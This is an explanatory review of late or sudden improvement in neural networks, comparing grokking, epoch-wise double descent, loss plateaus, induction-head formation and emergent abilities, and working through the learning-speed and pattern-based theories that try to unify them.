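# Grokking, epoch-wise double descent and emergent abilities: one phenomenon or several?

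## Five kinds of late or sudden improvement in neural networks

Neural networks usually improve quickly at the start of training and then more and more slowly. Researchers have also described networks that improve late, suddenly, or only after getting worse for a while. Five names for such behavior recur in the literature: grokking, epoch-wise double descent, loss plateaus, induction-head formation and emergent abilities. The first four appear within a single training run, while emergent abilities appear when researchers compare finished models of increasing size. The curves look alike, and some theories hold that two or more of the five are one phenomenon. Judging those theories requires checking what each curve measures, because similar curves can come from quite different experiments.

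### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct answers on a set of examples called the training set. Researchers hold back other examples, called the test set (many papers say validation set), to check whether the network also answers correctly on examples it wasn't trained on. Each step normally uses only a small batch of training examples, and one full pass through the training set is called an epoch. The starting weights are random and are determined by a number called the seed.

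Two kinds of score appear on the vertical axis. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's top answer is correct, and error is the remaining share. Loss measures how far off the network's predictions are, and training reduces it. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over examples. Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 1% to 30% while a wrong answer holds 40%, the loss on that example falls from 4.6 to 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but the accuracy on it stays at zero. Loss can also rise at constant accuracy if the network assigns more probability to answers that were already wrong.

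A low training loss does not show how the network achieves it. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) calls a solution memorizing if its training loss is about as low as that of the true rule but its loss on inputs in general is much higher, and generalizing if both losses are low. The interpolation threshold is the training time or model size at which a network first fits its training data almost perfectly. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favors solutions with small weights.

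### Grokking and the modular-arithmetic task

The standard task for studying grokking is modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Modulo 97, 50 + 60 is 13, because 110 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 13. Similarly, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. There are 97 possible dividends and 96 nonzero divisors, so there are only 9,312 division problems. Researchers train a network on some of these problems and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 50 comes after 49. Random guessing is right about once in 97 tries.

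Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the division table. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and uses components called attention heads to move information between positions in the sequence. This one had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. Its accuracy on the training examples was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half of the table stayed very low until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

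Power and colleagues made that run deliberately extreme, leaving out weight decay and extending training to a million steps to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Their other experiments mostly used weight decay and a tenth of the steps. On a different table, which lists the results of combining permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other interventions. When the training set held 25–30% of that table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With ample data, the training and validation curves tended to move together. On one formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps, even with 95% of its table in the training set.

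Whether a network groks modular arithmetic also depends on its size. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the modular division table for various primes, with ten seeds per size. They measured the delay in epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy. The smallest networks learned neither the training half nor the held-out half. Somewhat larger ones could generalize with no delay, even when Song and Ye estimated that they had room to memorize the whole training set. Only above a certain size did all ten seeds show a delay, and for the primes 197 and 199 this happened at no size they tried.

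The evidence is thinner outside such small tasks. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that large language models don't memorize most of their training data and then show a jump in most test performance. It does report "local" grokking, in which performance on a benchmark jumps after the loss on a related group of training data has leveled off. This is looser than the definition used here, which requires test performance to start near chance and rise long after the network fits its training set almost perfectly.

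### The other four

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues on a fixed dataset. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed this in image classifiers trained for up to 4,000 epochs on data in which a fraction of the images had been given wrong labels. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The rise comes near the interpolation threshold, and wrong labels make it larger, for reasons discussed in the next section. When test error follows the same curve as model size increases, with training time held fixed, the pattern is called model-wise double descent.

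A loss plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss barely changes before it drops sharply. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, produced one by training a one-layer transformer to add neighboring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17. They drew 256 new sequences at every step, so training loss and test loss were nearly equal. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, had found the same pattern in networks trained on a stream of new examples to identify which few bits of a long random string determine its label.

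An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that in language models with more than one layer, these heads form abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Their loss is lower on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, and this difference grows from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4.

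Emergent abilities appear on a different kind of plot, one of performance against scale (training compute or the number of parameters). Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Performance typically stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as depending on the model family and its data as much as on the ability. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call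 this definition the most widely used but prefer a stricter standard, under which a jump on a benchmark should count for little until someone identifies an internal mechanism that explains it.

| | Horizontal axis | Repeated or fresh data | Do training and test performance separate? | Does test performance get worse on the way? | Metric usually plotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Training time | Repeated | Yes, widely and for a long time | Hardly in accuracy, clearly in loss | Accuracy |
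| Epoch-wise double descent | Training time | Repeated | Yes | Yes, by definition | Test error |
| Loss plateau | Training time | Fresh | No | No | Loss |
| Induction-head formation | Training time, in tokens | Mostly fresh text | Hardly | Not on average, though for some tokens | Loss advantage of late over early tokens; attention scores |
| Emergent ability | Scale, with a separate model at each point | Mostly fresh text | Not the comparison at issue: a task score jumps while the training loss improves smoothly | Not in the typical curve | Accuracy or exact match on a task |

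The most fundamental difference is in the second column. A network that sees the same training examples repeatedly can memorize them, which can open a gap between training and test performance. With fresh data at every step, there is no fixed set of answers to memorize, so an explanation that relies on memorization cannot apply unchanged to a loss plateau. The word "plateau" is used in both cases, which obscures this difference. Bertolotti and Cazzola divide grokking into memorization, plateau and generalization phases, but the training loss is already near zero during their plateau phase, whereas in a loss plateau it is stuck at a high value.

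The "gets worse" column depends on the metric. In the original grokking run, validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, while validation accuracy looked flat. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) repeated the experiment and plotted a single run three ways. Accuracy shows the familiar grokking curve, the logarithm of accuracy shows a small double descent, and loss shows a large one. A grokking curve in accuracy and a double-descent curve in error or loss can therefore differ because of the metric as well as the phenomenon. Averages can also hide a decline on some tokens. Olsson and colleagues found that once induction heads had formed, their models did worse on tokens that broke an earlier pattern, such as the first "Mrs Potter" after two cases of "Mrs Dursley".

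### Delay, sharpness and unpredictability

Saying that an ability "appeared suddenly" can involve three separate claims: that it came late, that it came fast once it started, and that nobody could have foreseen it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute many such jumps to the choice of metric and distinguish the last two claims, which they call sharpness and unpredictability. Grokking adds the first claim, which is about delay.

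The delay in grokking is the time between when a network fits its training set and when its test performance rises. A loss plateau also involves a delay, but it runs from the start of training until training and test performance improve together.

Sharpness is the steepness of the improvement once it begins. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) measured it separately from delay by fitting the same S-shaped curve to training accuracy and to validation accuracy. If the midpoints of the two rises fall at times t_train and t_val, the relative delay is (t_val − t_train) / t_train, and the slope at the midpoint gives the sharpness. They tried this on a simple linear model and on a two-layer network trained to tell whether a string of bits contained an even or odd number of ones, with irrelevant random bits added to lengthen the delay. In both, the rise was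 gentler when the relative delay was longer. Neither system is a transformer, so the trend may not be general, but it shows that a long delay need not end in a steep jump. The original grokking run was also less abrupt than its reputation suggests. Its familiar plot has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the climb between step 100,000 and step one million look steep, even though those steps make up nine tenths of the run.

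Whether an improvement is unpredictable depends on the method used to predict it. Emergent abilities are defined as those that cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, but another method might predict them. The International AI Safety Report (2026) states that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are.

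Induction heads show that a sharp change can still be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed, and they acquired the ability to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An induction head relies on an earlier attention head that looks back at the previous token. The time when this precursor formed predicted the order in which the networks acquired the ability almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the drop in loss had practically begun. With its numbers fixed in advance, the precursor rule then gave correct time ranges for all ten runs of a wider network. However, in an artificial language where looking at the previous token is useful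 in itself, the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which induction heads could not form, and Howe had to combine it with a second signal. Such forecasts also require knowing the precursor in advance, which is seldom possible for the abilities of large models.

Chance also makes scaling curves harder to interpret. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a public family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. Models of the same size learned a simple repetition task at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. When a scaling curve has only one model at each size, a jump between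 neighboring points may therefore reflect the random seed as well as scale.

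## Why test error can fall, rise and fall again during training

A common rule for training neural networks is to stop when test error starts to rise, because a network is thought to learn general regularities first and then overfit, meaning that it learns accidents of its training set. In epoch-wise double descent, this rule can stop training too early, because test error falls again after the rise, sometimes to a lower level than before. One of the two main explanations links the rise to the point when the network becomes just able to fit its training data. The other is that parts of the network learn at different speeds, so one part is already overfitting when another has hardly begun to learn.

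### The experiments and effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues studied the effect in two image classifiers, a plain five-layer convolutional network and the widely used 18-layer ResNet-18. They trained both on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 also on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Before training, they gave some images random wrong labels, which stayed the same in every epoch. The effect appeared in every combination they report with 10% to 20% wrong labels, and in none without added wrong labels. It also appeared with three optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes) and three schedules for the step size.

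The pattern also depended on network size. With 20% wrong labels, the test error of the smallest ResNets only fell. The error of medium-sized ones, which could barely fit the training set by the end, fell and then rose. Only large ones showed the second descent. Nakkiran and colleagues believed that nobody had proposed the effect before, but Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, point to an observation by Baldi and Chauvin in 1991.

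To explain double descent in training time and in model size together, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure. It is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

They set ε to 0.1. The procedure includes the network, the optimizer and the training time, so training longer raises the EMC, as enlarging the network does. They hypothesize that raising the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, but may lower or raise test error when the two are close.

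The intuition is that near the threshold the network has essentially one way to fit the data, so forcing it to fit wrong labels distorts what it has learned about everything else. Well past the threshold there are many ways, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with little damage to the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal. They had no principled way to choose ε and could not say how wide the critical interval around the threshold should be. Their results also suggest that training time and model size are not interchangeable. Without added wrong labels, test error for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and for translation transformers peaked as model size grew, but not over training time.

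### Adding up two trade-offs

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) proposed the explanation based on learning speeds. It starts from the bias-variance trade-off. Bias is the error that remains because a model has not yet captured the true rule, and variance is the error from fitting the noise in one training set. Training lowers bias and raises variance, which gives test error a single dip. Heckel and Yilmaz argue that a network has several such trade-offs, and that the error from each reaches its lowest point at a different time.

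Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, is simple enough to show this exactly. Suppose the true rule is

y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + z,

where z is random noise with variance σ² and feature xᵢ varies independently of the others with variance σᵢ². There are n training examples, many more than there are features. All the weights start at zero. Training moves weight i toward the value that best fits the training set, which is not quite θᵢ but θᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is an error due to the noise in the labels. Each step covers a fixed fraction ησᵢ² of the remaining distance, where η is the step size. After t steps, the fraction of the distance still to go is

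qᵢ = (1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ,

which falls from 1 to 0. High-variance features have a larger σᵢ², so the model learns them faster. The weight at that point is (1 − qᵢ)(θᵢ + eᵢ), and it misses the true value by −qᵢθᵢ + (1 − qᵢ)eᵢ. The last steps are to square this, average over the noise and multiply by σᵢ², because a wrong weight does more harm on a feature that varies more. The cross term disappears because eᵢ is zero on average. The contribution of feature i to the test error is therefore

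B qᵢ² + V (1 − qᵢ)², with B = σᵢ²θᵢ² and V = σ²/n.

B measures how much of the answer comes from the feature (its signal), and V measures the error from fitting the noise. As q falls, the feature's contribution drops from B to a minimum of BV/(B + V) at q = V/(B + V), then climbs to V. Every feature has the same V, but q falls at the same rate for features of the same scale, so a group of them can be treated as one direction with its own B and V. A group of fifty has fifty times the V of one feature.

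The table compares a fast direction with B = 1 and V = 0.5 to a slow one with B = 1 and V = 0.1. The model learns the slow direction 1,000 times more slowly. In each unit of time, the fast direction's q shrinks to about 37% of its value. The totals leave out noise in the test labels, which no model can predict.

| Moment | Time | Fast direction | Slow direction | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
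| Start | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Fast direction at its best | 1.1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Peak | 6.2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| Slow direction at its best | 2,400 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| End | Very late | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Total test error falls, rises and falls again, although the error from each direction dips only once. The fast direction produces both the first descent and the rise, and its error never comes back down after it overfits. The second descent comes entirely from the slow direction.

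If the model learned both directions at the same speed, they would share one q and the total error would be 2q² + 0.6(1 − q)². This is a parabola in q, so the error would fall once, from 2 to 0.46, and then rise to 0.60. The error gets lowest when both directions reach their individual minima at the same step, as Heckel and Yilmaz prove for the general case. In this example, the model would have to learn the second direction about 2.2 times as fast as the first, and the minimum error would be 0.42.

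The formula also shows why wrong labels matter. Without noise, V is zero and each contribution can only fall. A little noise isn't enough to cause a rise, because the slow direction's steady improvement can outweigh slight overfitting in the fast one. In this example, the rise vanishes if the fast direction's V is below about 0.065. With V back at 0.5, it vanishes if the two directions' speeds differ by less than a factor of about 20.

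Heckel and Yilmaz checked the formula by simulating a regression with 4,200 examples and 700 features, of which 600 were fast and 100 were slow. Averaged over 100 runs, the true error had the predicted shape but was slightly higher than the formula gave.

The effective-complexity account has trouble explaining this example. A regression with far more noisy examples than features never fits its training set perfectly, however long it trains, so it stays below the interpolation threshold. On that account, longer training should only lower the test error, but the error rises. Nakkiran and colleagues stated their hypothesis only for neural networks, so the regression doesn't refute it, but it shows that double descent over training time can occur without the model crossing that threshold.

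### Making the second descent disappear

If unequal learning speeds also cause double descent in real networks, adjusting the speeds should remove it. Heckel and Yilmaz tried this on the five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. They examined how strongly the untrained network's outputs respond to changes in each layer's weights, and concluded that the final layer would learn much faster than the convolutional layers before it. A smaller step size for the final layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error reached during training. A smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed double descent in ResNet-18.

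The mathematical support for these experiments is limited. For neural networks, Heckel and Yilmaz proved only an upper bound on the error, and only for extremely wide two-layer networks. For deeper networks, they used the theory as a guide to what to try. They also found another sign that double descent in training time differs from double descent in model size. In the five-layer network, variance kept increasing during training, whereas studies usually find that it rises and then falls as model size increases.

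Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, built a different linear model, in which noise affects only the fast directions. It predicts that double descent occurs only above a minimum amount of noise, and that with a lot of noise the second minimum is no better than the first. They tested this on ResNet-18 networks of several widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% wrong labels and ten random seeds per setting. Below 2.5% wrong labels, they saw no double descent at any width. At 2.5%, the wider networks showed a small bump about as large as the random jitter in the curve, and above 2.5% double descent was clear. At 10%, the first minimum was lower than the second, so stopping early gave the best network. Nakkiran and colleagues had found cases with 10% wrong labels in which the network was better at the end of training, so the noise level at which stopping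 early becomes the better choice probably depends on the training recipe.

Stephenson and Lee then eliminated double descent in two ways. First, they removed what they took to be the slow features. They broke the training images down into principal components, the directions along which the images vary most, and kept only the 100 largest of about 3,000. These hold 90% of the variance and mostly describe coarse shapes and shading. Double descent disappeared, though the network could still fit its training set. Test error was higher, as expected if the discarded details were slow to learn but useful. However, the test images kept all their details, so the mismatch between training and test images may explain some of the increase.

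The second way was to change the network's final layer instead of the images. At various points in training, Stephenson and Lee used a formula to approximate the values that layer's weights would reach after unlimited training. They replaced the weights with those values and left the earlier layers unchanged. With 0% to 40% of the labels wrong, the resulting networks showed no double descent, and their test error was no higher than that of normally trained networks. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces part of the effect to a mismatch between the final layer and the layers before it.

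Stephenson and Lee go too far in presenting their second method as a strict counterexample to the effective-complexity hypothesis. The network passes the threshold without a rise in test error, but the hypothesis is only that test error may rise near the threshold, not that it must. Their experiments do expose a weakness in the hypothesis, which indicates roughly when a rise is possible but doesn't explain why the rise vanishes when one layer learns more slowly or when fine detail is missing from the images.

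### Alignment, size and the strength of features

In the regression formula, each direction's error depends only on its own signal and noise. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, analyzed a case in which the directions interfere with each other. They used a teacher-student setup, in which one linear model (the teacher) generates the labels and another (the student) learns from them. The student sees the teacher's inputs after a transformation that makes some features strong and others weak, and it learns the strong ones faster. The number of examples is comparable to the number of features rather than much larger. Using a technique from statistical physics called the replica method, Pezeshki and colleagues reduced the student's many weights to two numbers:

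test error = ½ (1 + Q − 2R)

R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, and Q measures how large the student's weights are. Early in training, R grows and the error falls. Then the student overfits the strong features, Q increases faster than 2R, and the error rises. Later the student learns the weak features, R grows again, and the error falls again. If the weak features are weak enough, the student practically never learns them, and the error follows the ordinary U-shaped curve.

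The main formulas assume that the labels contain no noise. The student can still overfit, because the part of the label that depends on the weak features looks like noise until the student has learned those features. This fits the view of Nakkiran and colleagues that wrong labels are only one way to make a task hard for a network to fit.

Pezeshki and colleagues compared the formulas with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, averaging over 50 seeds and varying the weight decay. With little weight decay, both the networks and the linear model showed double descent. With a moderate amount, both overfitted without recovering, because learning the weak features takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Only the shapes of the curves match, since the networks' error is the share of misclassified images and the linear model's is an average squared difference. Pezeshki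 and colleagues also suggested that grokking might be an extreme case, in which the model learns the slow features long after the training loss has become very small.

Olmin and Lindsten added a second layer to the linear model and found that the speed at which it learns a direction then depends on how strongly that direction is correlated with the answer, as well as on feature strength. Either factor can dominate, depending on the starting weights and step sizes. The learning speeds in a deep network may have further causes that no linear model contains.

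The makeup of the data may be one cause of epoch-wise double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes networks that sort simulated particle collisions into four classes. The networks showed epoch-wise double descent when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were balanced. The paper suggests this happens because the imbalance changes how fast the networks learn individual features. However, the unbalanced dataset had 7 million events and the balanced one had 800,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

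### How a network can fit wrong labels and still generalize

Learning speeds explain the shape of the curve better than its final level. In the regression formula, the error at the end of training is the sum of the V terms, which is small only if fitting the noise does little harm. With many more examples than features, the harm is small because the noise largely averages out. But a large network can learn nearly every wrong label individually and still classify new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting.

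For this reason, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) argue in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* that existing accounts based on learning speeds, or on noise acting as regularization, are incomplete. They looked for a further mechanism in fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. Only the seven-layer network showed double descent in test loss. For about 100 epochs it learned only the correctly labeled images. From then until about epoch 7,000 it also learned the wrong labels, and test loss rose. After that, test loss fell even though the network continued to fit the wrong labels. By the end, the three- and five-layer networks fitted both kinds of label about equally well but had no second descent, so fitting the training data is not enough to produce one.

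Kubo and colleagues then compared how the networks process correctly and incorrectly labeled images of the same class, for example frogs labeled "frog" and frogs labeled as something else. For each layer, they averaged the activations (the outputs of its units) over each group and measured how similar the two averages were. The averages were nearly identical at first, but moved apart as the networks learned the wrong labels, mostly in the later layers. The separation began around epoch 1,000 in the five- and seven-layer networks, and was later and weaker in the three-layer one. In the two deeper networks, correctly classified test images produced activations like those of correctly labeled training images, while misclassified test images produced activations like those of mislabeled training images.

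They also found one unit in the second hidden layer of the seven-layer network whose activation grew to more than ten times the typical size in that layer. It began growing at about the time test loss started to fall again. The strength of its response depended on what the image showed and hardly at all on the image's assigned label. Kubo and colleagues propose that this unit helps compress the general pattern of the images into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to memorize the wrong labels.

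The separation of the two groups is well documented in these networks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the five-layer network also showed it and had no double descent. The evidence for the large unit's role is mainly its timing in a single network. Similar units appeared in the two smaller networks just before training ended at a million epochs, but there had been no second descent by then. A more direct test would be to suppress the unit during training and see whether test loss still falls.

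## The theory that grokking and double descent are patterns learned at different speeds

Pezeshki and colleagues suggested only in passing that grokking might be an extreme case of epoch-wise double descent. Davies and colleagues presented a full theory of the connection at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. They say that Power and colleagues distinguished grokking from double descent because generalization in grokking comes so far past the interpolation threshold. The new theory treats both as instances of the same learning dynamics.

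The theory treats a network as a collection of patterns. A pattern is one mechanism by which the network classifies some of its inputs. A network might memorize certain examples and apply a rule of thumb to others, for instance, and each of these mechanisms has its own speed and its own quality of generalization. Davies and colleagues make two claims about them:

- Claim 1: Grokking and epoch-wise double descent both occur when slow patterns generalize well and training ultimately favors them, but faster patterns that generalize poorly come first.
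- Claim 2: Patterns develop with model size much as they develop with training time, so the same dynamics should appear along either axis.

Claim 2 resembles the effective-complexity hypothesis, which also puts model size and training time on one scale. Davies and colleagues chose not to commit to that or any other measure of capacity.

### A model with three patterns

To support Claim 1, Davies and colleagues wrote down a simple mathematical model. The probability that pattern i classifies a training example correctly at step t is

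pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ))),

which is an S-shaped curve. The ceiling γᵢ is the share of training examples that the pattern eventually handles, bᵢ is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and αᵢ sets how steeply it rises. Davies and colleagues call αᵢ the learning speed, but when a pattern arrives depends mostly on bᵢ, so a "slow" pattern can arrive late and still rise steeply.

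The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The model assumes that the patterns succeed independently of each other, which gives

training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For test accuracy, each pattern also has a generalization parameter gᵢ, from 0 (always wrong on new inputs) to 1 (always right). Let A be any set of patterns, P_A the probability that exactly those patterns succeed on a training example, and G(A) the average of their g values. Then

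test accuracy = Σ P_A G(A),

where the sum runs over all possible sets, and the empty set contributes nothing.

The last ingredient is the preferred pattern. It represents inductive bias, the tendency of training to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If pattern k is preferred, G(A) equals g_k for every set A that contains k.

Three patterns are enough to produce both grokking and double descent. The heuristic pattern is learned fast and generalizes well. The overfitting pattern is learned a little more slowly and generalizes poorly. The slow-generalizing pattern is learned last, generalizes well and is preferred over the other two. Davies and colleagues move from double descent to grokking by changing only the upper limits of the heuristic and slow-generalizing patterns.

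For example, suppose g is 1 for the heuristic and the slow pattern, and 0 for the overfitting pattern. Suppose also that the overfitting pattern has a ceiling of 1, so it eventually fits the whole training set, and that each pattern reaches its ceiling before the next one starts.

Double descent occurs if, for example, the heuristic's ceiling is 0.6 and the slow pattern's is 0.7. At first only the heuristic has an effect, and training and test accuracy are both 0.6. Then the overfitting pattern fits everything. On 60% of the examples both patterns now succeed, and their average g is 0.5. On the other 40% only the overfitting pattern succeeds, and g is 0. Test accuracy drops to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Finally the slow pattern succeeds on 70% of the examples, where it overrides the others because it is preferred. Accuracy on the remaining 30% is still 0.3, so overall test accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3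 = 0.79. Test error therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.7, then falls to 0.21.

For grokking, if the heuristic's ceiling is 0.02 and the slow pattern's is 1, the same arithmetic gives a test accuracy of 0.02, then 0.01, then 1.

| Patterns at work | Double descent: training accuracy | Double descent: test accuracy | Grokking: training accuracy | Grokking: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
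| Heuristic and overfitting | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three, none preferred | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under this theory, grokking and double descent have no sharp border between them. For example, ceilings of 0.3 and 0.85 give values of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.87, and neither name fits that result well.

The last row of the table shows that without the preferred pattern, the network in the grokking example would never get beyond 50% on the test set, because the overfitting pattern would keep spoiling half of the answers. The sum of bias-variance trade-offs from the previous section has the same limitation, because the fast direction overfits and its error never comes back down. Grokking ends in nearly perfect test accuracy, so something has to undo the damage from memorization. In this model the preference does that, but the model doesn't explain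 where the preference comes from.

### Grokking as networks get larger

Claim 2 implies that grokking should also appear as network size increases, with training time held fixed. To test this, Davies and colleagues trained transformers on division modulo 97. Each network had two layers and one attention head, but the networks differed in the length of the vectors that represent each symbol. Training typically ran for 400,000 steps.

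Davies and colleagues plotted loss against both network size and training time. At a given size, test loss first fell, then rose steeply from about the point where the network fitted its training set, and then fell again. At a given number of steps, test loss followed the same pattern as network size increased, provided there were enough steps for the loss to eventually get low. After 400,000 steps, networks in a range of sizes fitted the training set but did not generalize, while larger ones did both. Davies and colleagues call this model-wise grokking and were the first to demonstrate it.

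The result agrees with Claim 2, but larger networks tend to learn more per step, so after the same number of steps they may just be further along the same course. Increasing a network's size would then have the same effect as training it for longer. That wouldn't contradict Claim 2, but it would make the claim much less interesting, because the gap between medium-sized and large networks might close if all of them trained for longer.

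Song and Ye provide mixed evidence. They measured separate timescales for memorization and generalization in networks of different sizes. The size at which the two timescales become equal correlates with the size at which grokking begins, across different primes and training settings. This supports the idea that relative speed matters. But the networks that generalized with no delay were smaller than those that memorized first, which is the reverse of what we would expect from Claim 2.

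Nakkiran and colleagues, and also Heckel and Yilmaz, found differences between double descent in training time and double descent in model size. These differences also fit poorly with Claim 2.

### The early bump from dividing zero

In the original grokking run, test accuracy seems to stay near chance until about step 100,000. The three-pattern model implies that accuracy should rise and fall slightly early on if the network quickly learns any rule that generalizes. Davies and colleagues found this small rise and fall, and the network does learn early in training that zero divided by any other number is zero.

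At the peak, the network answered 96 test problems correctly. This fits the heuristic if half of the table is in the test set, as in the original run. Of those 4,656 problems, about 48 have zero as the dividend, and the heuristic answers these correctly. Random guessing on the other 4,608 adds about 48 correct answers, for a total of about 96, or 2%. This is twice the chance level, and it is the source of the heuristic's 0.02 ceiling in the example above.

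Accuracy on the other problems then fell below chance. Davies and colleagues think the likely cause is that the answer to one division problem is usually wrong for every other problem with the same dividend or the same divisor. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49 modulo 97, and no other problem with 1 as the dividend or 2 as the divisor has that answer. A network that has memorized this answer and is biased toward 49 when the dividend is 1 or the divisor is 2 will therefore be wrong on every held-out problem of that kind.

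The bump is good evidence that a fast, well-generalizing pattern exists even in a task where early learning looks like pure memorization. It is weaker evidence for the model's arithmetic. In the model, accuracy halves because the overfitting pattern causes errors on half the cases the heuristic had been getting right, but according to Davies and colleagues, the network lost accuracy on problems other than the zero problems. If the network still got all 48 zero problems right and got everything else wrong, its accuracy would also halve, but for a different reason.

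### What the model assumes

The S-shaped curves are an assumption of the pattern model, whereas Heckel and Yilmaz, and also Pezeshki and colleagues, derived their learning speeds from gradient descent, the standard rule for changing the weights. In the pattern model, the length of the grokking delay comes from choosing a large b for the slow pattern. The model can therefore describe a delay but not predict one, because it doesn't explain why memorizing a division table should be quicker than finding the rule behind it.

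A unifying description can be useful before anyone can explain why it holds. This one implies that researchers could look for a well-generalizing mechanism developing inside the network before it takes over. Davies and colleagues point out that Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had observed such a mechanism forming when they reverse-engineered a transformer trained on modular addition.

The model's flexibility is a more serious problem. Each pattern has four adjustable numbers, so three patterns have twelve, plus the choice of which pattern to prefer. If the slow pattern's g is 0 instead of 1, test accuracy in the double-descent example ends at 0.09, which is ordinary, steadily worsening overfitting. Two more patterns could add another dip. In the model, training accuracy can never fall, and test accuracy can fall only while a pattern is growing that generalizes worse than those already in use.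 But many curves meet these conditions, so the model's ability to produce both double descent and grokking is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

Some of the assumptions are harmless, such as the one that patterns succeed independently. Real patterns probably don't, since an easy example is likely to be easy for several of them, but in the double-descent example, changing the overlap between the heuristic and the slow pattern only moves the final accuracy between 0.70 and 0.85.

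More importantly, in the model, whether the network classifies an input correctly depends on whether the input was in the training set. Davies and colleagues concede in a footnote that this doesn't make sense for a real network, where the answer depends only on the input and the weights. They include it to represent overfitting, and suggest that each pattern also takes over a set of new inputs, with g being the share of these it classifies correctly. In an appendix they offer another version, in which a test input that several patterns could handle is assigned to one of them at random, while a preferred pattern doesn't share its inputs with others.

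Both readings make the model's calculations consistent, but neither explains how a mechanism for memorizing one set of examples interferes with the answers to others. A theory of the dip in test performance needs to explain that interference, and the model uses an average instead.

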